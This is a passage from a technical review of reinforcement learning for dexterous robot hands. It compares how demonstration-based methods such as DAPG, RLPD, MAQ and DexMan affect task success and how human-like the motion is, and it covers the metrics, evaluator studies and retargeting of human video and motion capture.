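This would have been a good test of whether human-like movement lasts. The experiment kept the original settings, so by round 600 the imitation factor had fallen below one part in a trillion. Any human style in the final policy must have survived hundreds of rounds with almost no pull towards the recordings. But the paper reports only success rates, so it doesn't show whether the hand still moved like a person's or had picked up the sensor's jitter.

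Jain and colleagues also found that success depends on which demonstrations are used. A policy trained for 100 rounds on a strip of table 30 centimetres wide succeeded more than 95 percent of the time there, but only 69 percent of the time on an area 50 centimetres wide. To cover the larger area, they added either 20 demonstrations at random positions or 20 "corrective" ones at positions where an earlier policy had failed. After 200 rounds of training, the policy succeeded 7 percent of the time with the random demonstrations and 67 percent with the corrective ones. The corrective approach requires training two policies, and it brought no clear benefit when only 10 of the 30 demonstrations were new.

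Arunachalam and colleagues collected demonstrations with only one ordinary camera. Four untrained volunteers each demonstrated the cube rotation, taking 210 seconds on average. The method ignores depth and holds the robot's fingertips at a fixed height above the palm, which limits the motions a person can demonstrate. The team ran DAPG only in simulation, because training on the real hand would have taken days and might have damaged it.

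### When the recordings don't fit the robot

DAPG copies actions, but the right action depends on the body that performs it. Radosavovic and colleagues tested this by keeping the original relocate demonstrations while making the hand 16 or 32 times heavier, removing two or three fingers, or replacing the ball with another object, such as a banana. DAPG did worse than their own method, SOIL (state-only imitation learning), in every case.

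SOIL discards the recorded actions and keeps only the states. A separate network h learns from the robot's own attempts which action leads from one state to the next, and then fills in the gaps:

a′ = h(s_t, s_{t+1})

The rest of the update is the same as in DAPG, with a′ in place of the recorded action. A heavier hand needs more force to follow the same path, and h can learn this from experience. With the original hand and ball, SOIL performed about as well as DAPG, and its movements looked more realistic than those learned from scratch. The style may therefore come mostly from the recorded positions and less from the exact commands.

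A poor match between the demonstrations and the task may also explain a more recent failure. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025) ran a DAPG-style baseline on human recordings converted to robot joint angles. It failed with a sparse reward and averaged 38 percent success with a dense one, varying widely between runs. The recordings came from a general collection of people handling objects, not from people operating the simulated robot. Singh and colleagues suggest that policy gradients inherently struggle with sparse rewards, but the original DAPG handled them well with demonstrations of the same task on the same hand, so the match probably matters a great deal.

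### What has replaced DAPG

Combining sparse rewards with demonstrations is still standard. *DexArena* (November 2026), a benchmark for long dexterous tasks, uses a sparse reward for every task to avoid reward engineering and adds human demonstrations to the reinforcement learning. One of its baselines is RLPD, which draws half of each training batch from demonstrations. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares its method with RLPD and several newer methods, but not with DAPG.

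Many newer methods start with a stronger clone. *RFS* (2026) used an augmented-reality headset to collect about 400 demonstrations per task, 16 times as many as DAPG, and trained a generative model on them. Such a model can represent several ways of doing the same thing instead of averaging them. The clone had only moderate success, and reinforcement learning then refined it.

Some methods also keep the clone in place permanently. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025), the robot's action is the clone's action plus a small learned correction:

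a = a_clone(s) + Δ(s)

The researchers used this method to train a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands, including on a task where it passes a package from one hand to the other. In DAPG, the policy has to keep its human style after the pull towards the recordings has gone. In this method, the clone contributes to every action, so the hand's motion can't stray far from what the clone learned by copying, as long as the corrections stay small.

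People can also step in during training. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), an operator takes over when the policy is about to fail and demonstrates a recovery. The policy is then trained with reinforcement learning. On the four tasks where an operator could take over, these corrections raised success more than the same number of ordinary demonstrations. Takeover wasn't possible on the fifth task, rotating a marker within the hand, so the policy went directly from imitation to reinforcement learning.

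## Does any use of demonstrations make the motion human-like?

The evidence that DAPG's hands moved like human hands came from its researchers watching their own videos. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured human-likeness on the same four tasks by calculating how far several trained hands strayed from recorded movements and by asking 19 people to compare videos. One hand, trained partly on demonstrations, opened the door in 96 percent of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand and pulled the door without holding on properly.

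### Measuring the distance from a person

Guo and colleagues split the 25 recordings for each task into 22 for training and 3 for testing. They then compared each agent's attempts with the three test recordings in two ways.

Dynamic time warping matches the steps of two sequences in order. One step can match several in the other sequence, so a slow movement can line up with a fast one. The distance is the smallest total difference between matched steps that any such matching gives. The Wasserstein distance ignores order and treats each sequence as a collection of points. It measures how far, on average, the points in one collection have to move to match the other.

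Suppose a person bends one joint through 0, 10 and 20 degrees:

| Robot's joint angles | Dynamic time warping | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 20, 20 (half the speed) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 20 (skips the middle) | 10 | 3.3 |
| 5, 15, 25 (always 5° more bent) | 15 | 5 |
| 20, 10, 0 (backwards) | 40 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues calculated both distances for actions and for states. On the door task, an action has 28 numbers and a state has 39. According to the Farama Foundation, 27 of the state's numbers are joint angles of the arm and hand, and the rest describe the latch, the door, and the positions of the palm and handle.

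They then converted each distance d into a score:

score = 1 − (d_agent − d_human) / (d_random − d_human)

Here d_human is the distance among the test recordings, and d_random is the distance from them to a random agent. A score of 1 should mean that the agent differs from the test recordings only as much as they differ from each other, and 0 means it is no closer to them than the random agent. On the door task, the time-warping distances between states were 193 for people, 644 for the random agent and 673 for the agent that used the back of its hand, so that agent's score is −0.06.

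Even a person would rarely score 1. The distances Guo and colleagues list between the human training and test recordings convert to scores of about 0.80 on door, 0.51 on hammer and 0.71 on relocate. This is probably because d_human includes the distance from each test recording to itself, which is always zero. With three test recordings, that would be three of the nine comparisons. Leaving them out would raise the door figure from 193 to 290, close to the 285 between the training and test recordings. Motion that scores 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the task, is therefore as close to the test recordings as another human recording is.

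### Data for values, or limits on action

The hand that used its back was trained with RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), a method that Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. Like DDPGfD, it trains a critic Q(s, a), and it draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts. For each step in the batch, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

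r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the current policy would take there. In a demonstration, the person supplies s, a and s′, but a′ comes from the robot. The recording therefore helps the critic learn that turning the latch leads to reward, while the critic estimates the value of each state on the assumption that the robot will carry on in its own way. The policy then shifts towards whatever action has the highest predicted return.

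This process uses demonstrations only as data for learning values, and no part of it trains the policy to imitate the person's actions. Ball and colleagues left out the initial cloning and the imitation term that DAPG uses so that the method could also learn from poor recordings and improve on them.

They can also limit what the robot is able to do. Guo and colleagues did this with Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), which makes the policy choose from a small set of movement segments learned from the recordings. They combined MAQ with RLPD and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a similar algorithm that uses no demonstrations. Together, the four agents separate the two uses:

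| Agent | Use of recordings | State score, door | Success, door | Average state score, three tasks | Average success, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | −0.39 | 43% | −0.68 | 15% |
| RLPD | Data for values | −0.06 | 96% | −0.02 | 70% |
| MAQ+SAC | Limits on action | 0.80 | 56% | 0.55 | 23% |
| MAQ+RLPD | Both | 0.76 | 93% | 0.57 | 55% |

The scores use dynamic time warping, and the averages leave out the pen because its recordings probably came from a trained policy.

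Using demonstrations as data greatly increased success but left the hand's movement about as far from human movement as a random agent's. Using them to limit the hand's actions brought the movement close to the recordings but increased success much less. Using them in both ways raised success again and hardly changed how closely the movement matched the recordings.

MAQ+RLPD differs from the original RLPD in more than its added set of segments. Guo and colleagues built it on a version of SAC for discrete choices and added RLPD's half-and-half sampling, so some of the difference in success between RLPD and MAQ+RLPD may come from the underlying algorithm. The change of algorithm is unlikely to explain the gap in similarity, because that gap is so large and also appears with SAC.

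Imitation alone did not bring the hand's motion close to the recordings either. A policy trained only by behaviour cloning averaged 0.04 on states across the same three tasks and succeeded about 1 percent of the time. Its actions were closer to the human ones (0.42 to 0.47), which would be expected if small errors accumulate. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains on the recordings before it practises, averaged 0.16 on states and succeeded 6 percent of the time.

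Guo and colleagues did not test DAPG, so no one has yet measured how human-like its motion is. RLPD's result doesn't contradict the earlier reports about DAPG, because RLPD starts from a random policy, whereas DAPG starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations. The knob and cube experiments suggested that the starting point matters most.

### Did the reward favour the back of the hand?

The agents appear to have used the dense reward. The instructions in Guo and colleagues' published code run every agent on the standard *D4RL* environments, and their paper describes a door reward that grows as the door opens. SAC's 43 percent success on door also suggests a dense reward, because random exploration never succeeded on that task with a sparse one. However, Guo and colleagues at one point attribute MAQ+SAC's poor success to sparse rewards, and Fu and colleagues list sparse rewards among the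 features of the Adroit tasks.

It is less obvious that RLPD received the demonstrations, because the paper's list of agents trained on the 22 recordings doesn't include it. But the paper says elsewhere that RLPD, unlike SAC, uses demonstrations. In RLPD's settings, half of each batch comes from recordings, and the published code passes it a training dataset.

The door reward depends on how far the palm is from the handle, but not on which side of the hand touches the handle. If using the back of the hand puts the centre of the palm 5 centimetres further away, the reward falls by 0.005 per step, or 1 point over 200 steps. One extra step with the door fully open adds 20 points.

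Guo and colleagues report that RLPD earned substantially more reward than MAQ+RLPD on tasks where the two succeeded about equally often, because RLPD opened the door quickly and MAQ+RLPD opened it slowly. This is close to comparing an odd movement with a more natural one that has similar success, which was not possible with the *D4RL* recordings. RLPD's odd movement had the higher return, so the reward is misspecified for someone who prefers the slower movement.

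The reward doesn't necessarily favour the back of the hand itself, because the two hands also differed in speed. A fast hand that gripped the handle normally might have earned just as much. A sparse reward would probably have kept the incentive for speed, but the experiment didn't include an RLPD run with one.

### How the limits work

MAQ has two stages. In the first, it learns the segments:

1. A window of H steps slides along each recording. Each position gives a state s and the H actions that follow it, which together form a macro action m. With H = 9, the door recordings yield roughly 5,700 overlapping segments of 252 numbers each.
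2. A neural network, the encoder, compresses the state and the segment into a vector e.
3. The program replaces e with the nearest vector in a codebook, a list of K learned vectors. MAQ+RLPD uses K = 16.
4. A second network, the decoder, receives the chosen code e_k and the state, and tries to reconstruct the original segment.

Training minimises

‖m − m̃‖² + ‖sg[e] − e_k‖² + β‖e − sg[e_k]‖²

where m̃ is the reconstruction and sg[·] tells the algorithm to treat what is inside as a constant. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second moves the code towards the encoder's output, and the third, with β = 0.25, keeps the output near the code. This takes only three or four minutes because there are so few recordings.

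The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the policy selects one of the 16 codes based on the state instead of selecting an action directly. The decoder turns the code into nine actions suited to that state, and the hand carries out all nine before the policy selects another code. A 200-step attempt therefore takes about 22 choices. The reward is unchanged, so it still favors speed, but the policy is limited to movements that the decoder produces.

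This is why the limit lasts, whereas DAPG's imitation term fades. But the limit does not guarantee human-like motion. In a state unlike any in the recordings, the decoder may produce a segment that no person performed, and human segments can still combine into an odd movement.

*Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2022) had already restricted actions in this way. It used human recordings to learn a set of plausible single actions for each state, then let the algorithm choose among them. Guo and colleagues tested nearly the same method by setting H to 1 in MAQ+RLPD. Averaged over all four tasks, this gave a state score of 0.46, compared with 0.10 for RLPD and 0.56 for nine-step segments. Restricting single actions therefore accounted for most of the gain in similarity. Longer segments mattered more for success, which rose from 25 percent at one step to 52 percent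 at nine.

### What the limits cost

Across all four tasks, RLPD succeeded 68 percent of the time and MAQ+RLPD 52 percent. Most of the drop came from hammer, where success fell from 100 to 56 percent and varied widely between runs, and from pen, where it fell from 62 to 42 percent. Success fell 3 points on door and rose 3 points on relocate.

The time limit explains part of the loss on hammer. People took 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, but an attempt ends after 200, so a policy built from human segments has to work more than twice as fast. When Guo and colleagues allowed 450 steps, MAQ+RLPD's success rose to 72 percent, and the time-warping distance between states rose from 579 to 648. They regard the human-likeness as maintained, but the two distances are hard to compare because a longer attempt has more steps over which distance can add up.

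The limits helped weaker algorithms. MAQ raised IQL's success on the door task from 16 to 93 percent, presumably because choosing among 16 plausible movements is much easier than exploring 28 joint targets. But the MAQ hands never drove in the nail with either IQL or SAC.

The method also depends on good recordings. On the door task, MAQ+RLPD succeeded 48 percent of the time with a random quarter of the training recordings, but only 3 percent with the lowest-reward quarter, which were probably the slowest recordings given how the reward works. On the pen task, success fell less, from 42 percent with all the recordings to 20 percent with the lowest-reward quarter.

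### What people saw

In each question of the first test, a version of the Turing test, the 19 evaluators saw a human recording next to a video of one trained agent and had to pick the human. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the agent 50 percent of the time. In the second test, they saw two videos, often both of agents, and chose the more human-like one.

| | Mistaken for the human | Preferred in the second test | Success, four tasks |
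|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | – | 74% | 100% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| MAQ+SAC | 34% | 61% | 28% |
| MAQ+IQL | 32% | 61% | 39% |
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 43% | 11% |
| RLPD | 24% | 38% | 68% |
| IQL | 13% | 38% | 14% |
| SAC | 19% | 14% | 19% |

Evaluators found RLPD's motion slightly less human-like than behaviour cloning's, even though RLPD succeeded about six times as often.

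Success still affected the judgments, but it did not fully determine them. Several evaluators explained a low rating by saying that the hand could not lift the hammer or pick up the ball. Yet four evaluators ranked MAQ+IQL first on hammer, a task it never completed, while five ranked the human first.

Many comments described the faults that Rajeswaran and colleagues had pictured. One evaluator wrote of the RLPD hand that "its wrist performed a weird gesture and opened the door rudely." Others objected to a single finger sticking out from a grasp, or to a hand approaching the ball with its wrist instead of its palm. On the hammer task, evaluators liked how MAQ+RLPD aimed and struck several times, whereas RLPD drove the nail in with one very hard blow. Because the evaluators were outside the project, their judgments are better evidence than the DAPG researchers' own impressions.

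The sample was small. If every evaluator answered every question, each agent received 76 judgments in the first test, so MAQ+RLPD's 39 percent has a margin of about 11 points either way. The difference from RLPD is probably real but not certain. The 71 percent in the second test also calls for caution, because an agent's share of wins depends on its opponents, and half of the eight competitors were agents without MAQ.

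### A second level of codes

*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) ext1ends MAQ with a second codebook. The method, HiMAQ, matches the encoder's output to one of 64 fine "subaction" codes, then matches that code to one of 16 coarser action codes. The policy chooses a fine code, but the decoder receives only the corresponding coarse code.

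| Average over four tasks | State score, MAQ → HiMAQ | Success, MAQ → HiMAQ |
|---|---|---|
| With RLPD | 0.56 → 0.62 | 52% → 61% |
| With IQL | 0.64 → 0.67 | 39% → 68% |
| With SAC | 0.56 → 0.63 | 28% → 32% |

The gains in similarity are smaller than the usual variation between runs, which is about 0.10. The gains in success are uneven, and three-quarters of the improvement with IQL comes from the hammer task, where success rose from 0 to 87 percent. With half as many fine codes, hammer success reached only 27 percent, and Luqman and colleagues chose the number of codes using results on these same tasks.

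The higher success seems to come from how the policy chooses movements rather than from finer movements. Since only the coarse code reaches the decoder, the hand can still make at most 16 movements in any state, as with MAQ. When Luqman and colleagues kept the trained codebooks but let the RLPD policy choose a coarse code directly, success fell from 61 to 51 percent, about the same as for MAQ. The policy might, for instance, try a movement more often early in training if many fine codes lead to it.

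Luqman and colleagues' 22 evaluators mistook HiMAQ+RLPD for the human 43 percent of the time and MAQ+RLPD 37 percent of the time. With about 53 judgments per agent, the 6-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they ran no formal significance test. They also chose each video from the agent's best five of 25 attempts, so the percentages apply to good attempts rather than typical ones.

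The second test is more informative because it left out the weak agents and compared only the human recordings and the MAQ and HiMAQ hands. The human recordings won 71 percent of their comparisons, HiMAQ+RLPD won 54 percent, and MAQ+RLPD won 48 percent. This is a clear gap between MAQ+RLPD and people, although the two had looked almost level in the earlier study.

### Whose movements are the pen recordings?

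Both groups, like Fu and colleagues, describe the pen recordings as human, although Rajeswaran and colleagues had used a trained policy for theirs.

The lengths of the pen recordings also suggest that they came from a policy. The pen set listed by de Lazcano has exactly 5,000 steps in 25 episodes, an average of 200 each, as it would if a program ran a policy for 200 steps every time. The door set in de Lazcano's *human v2* has 6,729 steps, which does not divide evenly by 25, so its recordings must vary in length, as one would expect from people. A person's pen recordings could also have been cut to a fixed length, but the step count and the original account together make a policy the more likely source.

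If so, the pen scores measure closeness to another reinforcement learning policy, and the evaluators who tried to pick out the human were comparing two machines. This would explain several odd results:

- Every agent fooled evaluators most often on pen.
- Only two evaluators ranked the "human" pen video first, while six chose MAQ+IQL and five chose RLPD.
- RLPD's state score on pen was 0.48, but it was between −0.06 and 0.03 on the other tasks.

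Another possible explanation for the first two is that the base of the hand is fixed in the pen task and the movements are small, so viewers have less motion to judge. Luqman and colleagues' evaluators likewise found no reliable cue on this task. Either way, the pen results are poor evidence about human-likeness. Leaving them out strengthens the main contrast, since RLPD's average state score falls from 0.10 to −0.02 and MAQ+RLPD's stays at about 0.57. It also weakens the case for HiMAQ with RLPD, because more than half of its gain in success came from the pen task.

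### Is closeness to 25 recordings the same as naturalness?

People can hold a hammer or open a door in several normal ways, and 25 recordings cover only some of them. A hand that used a different but ordinary grip would score badly, just as some of the human training recordings do. On hammer, the human training recordings averaged 0.51, while MAQ+RLPD scored 0.68. MAQ+RLPD probably scored higher because its decoder produces typical movements near the middle of the recordings, while each person departs from the middle in some way. The higher score is not good evidence that the robot moved more naturally than the people it learned from.

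The measure also reflects task progress as well as posture. The state includes the position of the door or the ball, so a hand that finishes early differs in state from a person who is still working, even if its grip is perfect. Time warping corrects for some of this, but the Wasserstein distance does not. A negative score is also weaker evidence of unnatural motion than it seems, because a random agent probably stays near its starting position, where people begin too, whereas a fast and purposeful hand can travel much further from the recorded path.

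MAQ has an advantage on this measure because it learns to reproduce recordings from the same set as the test recordings. The evaluators' judgments don't depend on distance, and they broadly agree with the scores. Both put all the MAQ agents above all the agents without it, but they differ on the order within each group. MAQ+IQL has the highest state score, but people preferred MAQ+RLPD. SAC has the lowest average scores and came last in the second test, but IQL came last in the first. The distances can detect a large difference in style, such as the one between RLPD and MAQ+RLPD, but can't reliably rank similar agents.

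The recordings are not perfectly natural either, given the virtual-reality set-up and the added noise. Luqman and colleagues report that one evaluator judged a genuine relocate recording to be non-human because the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice. A robot that copied the overshoot would have matched the recording more closely but looked less human to that evaluator.

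## Can retargeted video and motion capture replace glove demonstrations?

The DAPG and MAQ hands learned from people who wore a glove and a headset to perform tasks in the simulator. That set-up records actions the simulated robot can carry out, but someone has to record every new task. Far more human hand movement exists as ordinary video, or as motion capture, in which cameras track people handling real objects. These recordings contain no robot actions, and human hands have different proportions and joints from the robot's. Retargeting converts the recorded hand poses into joint angles for the robot, and reinforcement learning then has to correct the conversion errors.

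### From a video to joint angles

The first step is to estimate where the hand and the object were in each frame. Most systems describe the hand with MANO, a standard model that represents the hand's shape and posture as a list of numbers and gives the positions of 21 points, such as the knuckles and fingertips. A separate program estimates the object's position and orientation.

The second step looks for a robot posture that puts the fingertips in the same places. Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, solve this problem for each time step t:

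minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − fᵢ(q_t)‖² + β‖q_t − q_{t−1}‖², subject to q_min ≤ q_t ≤ q_max

Here xᵢ is the position of the person's i-th fingertip, and fᵢ(q_t) is the position of the robot's i-th fingertip at joint angles q_t. The second term discourages jumps between frames, and the limits keep each joint within its range.

This objective doesn't fully determine the posture. Five fingertips have 15 coordinates, but the Adroit hand's fingers and thumb have 22 joints, so many postures can put the fingertips in the same places. The smoothness term then favours the posture closest to the previous one, which may not be how the person's fingers were bent. Matching more points along each finger leaves fewer possible postures.

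A learner that copies actions, such as DAPG, also needs to know what commands would produce the movement. Qin, Su and Wang (2022), in *From One Hand to Multiple Hands*, smooth the joint angles and then calculate the torques from the equations of motion:

τ = f_inv(q, q̇, q̈)

With position control, the retargeted angles can serve as the commands. However, video and motion capture record where the fingertips are, not how hard they press. A position-controlled joint pushes harder the further it is from its target. If the target puts a fingertip exactly on the surface of a hammer handle, the finger stops pushing when it arrives, and the hammer slips. The policy has to learn to squeeze the handle by trial and error.

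Errors in the estimated poses make this harder. On the DexYCB benchmark, the reconstruction pipeline that Kuang and colleagues built for AdaDex placed the hand's joints an average of 25 millimetres from their true positions, even with a depth camera. Two other recent methods were off by 42 and 168 millimetres. Part of the error may be a shift of the whole hand, but 25 millimetres is more than the thickness of a finger, enough to put a fingertip inside the handle or leave it in mid-air.

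### How much of the human movement to use

*DexMV* (2021) introduced a platform that pairs a camera system for recording people with a simulator for a many-fingered robot hand. Its main innovation was converting human videos into robot demonstrations, which were used to train several imitation learning algorithms. The demonstrations greatly improved task success, including on objects the policy had not seen, but these gains don't measure how human-like the motion was.

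Other early systems used much less of the movement. *DexVIP* (Mandikal and Grauman, 2022) took images of grasps from YouTube videos and rewarded a simulated hand for adopting similar poses while it learned to pick up objects. The images supplied a posture term that is hard to write by hand. In tests on 27 objects with a hand of 30 degrees of freedom, the method compared favourably both with methods that had no such prior and with methods that used demonstrations from special teleoperation equipment. It also trained faster. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between video and gloves, although rewarding human-like poses does not establish how human-like the resulting grasps were.

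Dasari, Gupta and Kumar (2022) took only one hand posture from the person. In *MyoDex* (2023), which adopted their method for a simulated hand, a planner first moves the hand into the posture the person had just before touching the object. Reinforcement learning then trains the hand to move the object along the recorded path. Because the posture comes from before contact, the method needs no information about the object's shape. The posture affects how the hand reaches the object, but the object's path alone doesn't determine what the fingers do next. As with DAPG after its imitation term has faded, training can preserve a human-like grip only if no other grip gets more reward.

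### One recorded hand, three robots

Qin, Su and Wang recorded whole movements with a single iPad. Their system built a simulated hand with the operator's proportions and 45 degrees of freedom, so the operator's estimated joint angles could drive it directly, without retargeting during the recording. Operators could collect about 60 successful relocate demonstrations per hour this way, compared with about 10 when they controlled a simulated Allegro Hand. The researchers then retargeted each recording to three robot hands: the Schunk, the Adroit and the four-fingered Allegro.

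Qin and colleagues trained policies with DAPG on 50 demonstrations per task and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning alone. They don't state the reward, but they used the same tasks and settings for both and mention no change of reward. The comparison therefore probably isolates the effect of the demonstrations, which the original DAPG experiment did not.

Success rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of hand and task. It stayed at zero when the Adroit hand had to move a mustard bottle, and it fell slightly when the Allegro Hand had to open a door:

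| Allegro Hand | Success without demonstrations | Success with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door, simulation | 69% | 65% |
| Flip a mug, simulation | 34% | 51% |
| Flip a mug, real robot | 4% | 44% |
| Move a familiar object, real robot | 22% | 78% |
| Move an unfamiliar object, real robot | 19% | 67% |

The difference in door opening is too small to mean anything, since the three training runs without demonstrations had a standard deviation of 38 points. But the policy trained with demonstrations grasped the handle, while the one trained without them pressed on the handle with great force and pulled the door open by friction alone.

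Success rates alone would have hidden the effect of the demonstrations, because two very different movements succeeded about equally often. This suggests that the reward was underspecified. It could still have been misspecified if pressing was faster and earned a higher return, but the published figures don't show that.

The policy trained with demonstrations succeeded more often on the real robot because of how it handled objects. The policy trained without them tended to hold an object with two fingers, and the object slipped out, while the policy trained with demonstrations used all four. To turn the mug upright, the policy trained without demonstrations gave it a quick push that worked in the simulator but rarely on the real table. The policy trained with them put a finger inside the mug and rotated the wrist. Qin and colleagues had varied friction and density while training both policies,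 but that did not prevent the fragile grips.

They conclude that human-like behaviour transfers better to real hardware. Their evidence for human-likeness is a set of pictures, and the policies trained with demonstrations were already better at most tasks in simulation, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the grip. Still, an unnatural grip can cause failures, as when a two-finger hold slips.

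### DexMan: contact targets from one video

Video and motion capture don't record robot actions for a policy to copy, so later systems mostly use motion tracking, which rewards the policy for staying close to a reference movement. *DexMan* (Hsieh, Tu and colleagues, 2025) does this using ordinary single-camera video and a simulated humanoid robot with two Shadow hands. It reconstructs the objects in 3D, estimates depth and hand poses, and retargets the wrists and fingers. A policy then learns small corrections to the retargeted movement.

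With a reference this noisy, strict tracking can force the hand into impossible positions. If the tracking is looser, the hand may avoid the object altogether, because touching it badly costs more than missing it. Hsieh and colleagues therefore add a reward for contact. Wherever a person's fingertip came within 3 centimetres of the object, or a knuckle at the base of a finger within 5, the nearest point v on the object becomes a target for the same part p of the robot's hand. Each pair earns an amount proportional to

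(1 + n·d) · e^(−400‖p − v‖²)

where n is the direction in which that part of the hand faces and d is the direction from it to the target. At a distance of 5 centimetres, the exponential is down to 0.37. The first factor is 2 when the part faces its target and 0 when it faces away, so a hand that touches the object with its back earns almost nothing. The Adroit door reward has no such term, so the RLPD hand could use its back at almost no cost. Nobody had to specify the contact points for DexMan by hand, because the program extracted them from the video.

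Hsieh and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the object stayed within 3 centimetres and 0.5 radians (29 degrees) of its reference at every step:

| Reward | Success, 50 real videos | Success, 50 AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 27.4% | 39.0% |
| Without the reward for following the object's path | 18.4% | 34.6% |
| Without the contact reward | 7.2% | 7.8% |

The introduction to the paper gives 37.0 percent for the generated videos. With accurate motion-capture data from another dataset, the method succeeded 44.3 percent of the time, compared with 25.3 percent for ManipTrans, an earlier tracking method. The drop from 44.3 to 27.4 percent roughly indicates how much estimating poses from video lowers the success rate, although the tasks also differed.

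The contact reward still doesn't account for which side of a shoe's surface the thumb is on. It depends on the distance to the target and the direction of the hand, so when the robot tried to pick up a shoe, its thumb settled on the outside instead of going in. In one generated video, a brush passed through the person's hand as it turned. The policy grasped and lifted the brush but failed to turn it.

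Hsieh and colleagues measured success and the movement of the object, not human-likeness. They say they prioritized completing the task over natural motion and that the robot's movements deviate from the person's. They worked only in simulation, with a friction coefficient of 4 for the hands. Ordinary materials have much less friction, so some successful holds might slip on a real robot.

### Better retargeting instead of a finger reward

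Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation*, put the effort into the reference itself. Their method, REGRIND, learns from one demonstration of a person using scissors or a screwdriver. It joins 21 points on the hand and 50 on the object into a mesh, and for each point pᵢ calculates

Lᵢ = pᵢ − (the average position of its neighbours in the mesh)

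Retargeting then finds the robot posture that changes these offsets as little as possible while keeping the joints within their limits and the fingers from passing through the object. If a thumb tip's neighbours lie on the handle of the scissors, the robot's thumb should end up in a similar place relative to the handle, whatever the thumb's length.

The policy adds a correction to the retargeted joint angles:

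target = q̄_t + α · π(q̄_t, o_t)

where q̄_t is the reference posture, o_t is what the robot senses and α scales the correction for each joint. The reward covers the object's movement and the wrist's pose, along with penalties on large or abrupt corrections. It has no term for matching the fingers to the person's. The fingers start close to the human posture because the corrections are small at first and each attempt starts from a point along the reference. The penalty on large corrections then gives them some reason to stay there.

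To test the retargeting, Feng and colleagues replaced it with a version that matches the hand and ignores the object, and left the reward and training unchanged:

| Task and hand | REGRIND, simulation | Retargeting without the object, simulation | REGRIND, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors, LEAP | 99.8% | 2.0% | 9 of 10 |
| Screwdriver, LEAP | 99.7% | 0% | 10 of 10 |
| Scissors, WUJI | 98.7% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
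| Screwdriver, WUJI | 98.8% | 3.1% | 9 of 10 |

The simpler retargeting often put fingers inside the object. The simulator becomes unstable when an attempt starts from such a position, so these references probably hurt learning more than they helped. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure with the real WUJI scissors to an inaccurate model of the scissors and to the hand's motors, which don't yield when pushed.

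REGRIND was also compared with a method in the style of DexMachina (2025), which uses the simulator to push the fingers out of the object after retargeting. In simulation, the two methods succeeded with the screwdriver about equally often, and the DexMachina-style method did so in more than 99 percent of attempts with either hand. Their policies again differed in quality on the real robots, where the DexMachina-style method succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts with the LEAP hand and 5 of 10 with the WUJI. Its grasps were unstable, and some of its movements were so aggressive that the hand overshot or hit the table.

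Feng and colleagues describe REGRIND's motion as fluid and human-like, but they report only success and the object's distance from its path. The tools also limit how the hand can move, since there are few ways to work scissors without putting fingers in the handles. REGRIND also does not learn from everyday video. The scissors recording came from a motion-capture dataset, the screwdriver recording needed four calibrated cameras as well as motion capture, and the robot needs motion capture to locate the tool while it works.

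### Predicting the movement for a new object

A single recording shows only one object in one place. *Learning Adaptive Dexterous Grasping from Single Demonstrations* (2025) uses one human demonstration to get human-like grasps with less reward design, and a training curriculum to extend them to new positions. Hong and Zhang instead trained a neural network on two motion-capture datasets to predict how a hand and an object will move next. They retarget the prediction to the robot and use it as the reference motion.

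Their reward is

R = R_follow + R_object + R_contact + 15·R_success

R_follow = 0.1·R_joints + R_position + R_orientation

R_object rewards moving the object along its predicted path, and R_contact requires the thumb and at least one other finger to touch the object. The terms in R_follow compare the finger joints and the hand's position and orientation with the reference, and each term is at most 1. Matching the predicted finger posture perfectly therefore adds at most 0.1 per step, while success adds 15. An unnatural grip that succeeded slightly more often would easily earn more reward.

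| Average success | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping, full method | 84% | 77% |
| Grasping, no reference | 35% | 30% |
| Grasping past an obstacle, full method | 66% | 63% |
| Grasping past an obstacle, no reference | 61% | 53% |

In the comparison without a reference, Hong and Zhang replaced the rewards for following the hand and the object with a reward for bringing the palm closer to the object. Because they replaced both rewards at once, the table doesn't isolate the value of human hand movement. Training became much slower when they removed R_object, but they didn't try removing R_follow alone, so the object's path may have provided most of the benefit.

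The predictor does help with objects outside its training data. On these, the method succeeded 86 percent of the time in simulation, compared with 21 percent for the single-demonstration method, which had to reuse an existing recording. Hong and Zhang measured only success, not how natural the hand motion was.

### AdaDex: one policy, two kinds of practice

AdaDex, by Kuang and colleagues, is designed to keep the human grip while moving the object to new places. It trains one policy on a clip a few seconds long, using two kinds of simulated environment in parallel.

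In a tracking environment, an attempt starts at some frame of the clip, and the goal is the position of the wrist and object a few frames later. The reward includes

10e^(−80d_o) + 5e^(−3θ_o) + e^(−40d_w) + 6e^(−θ_w)

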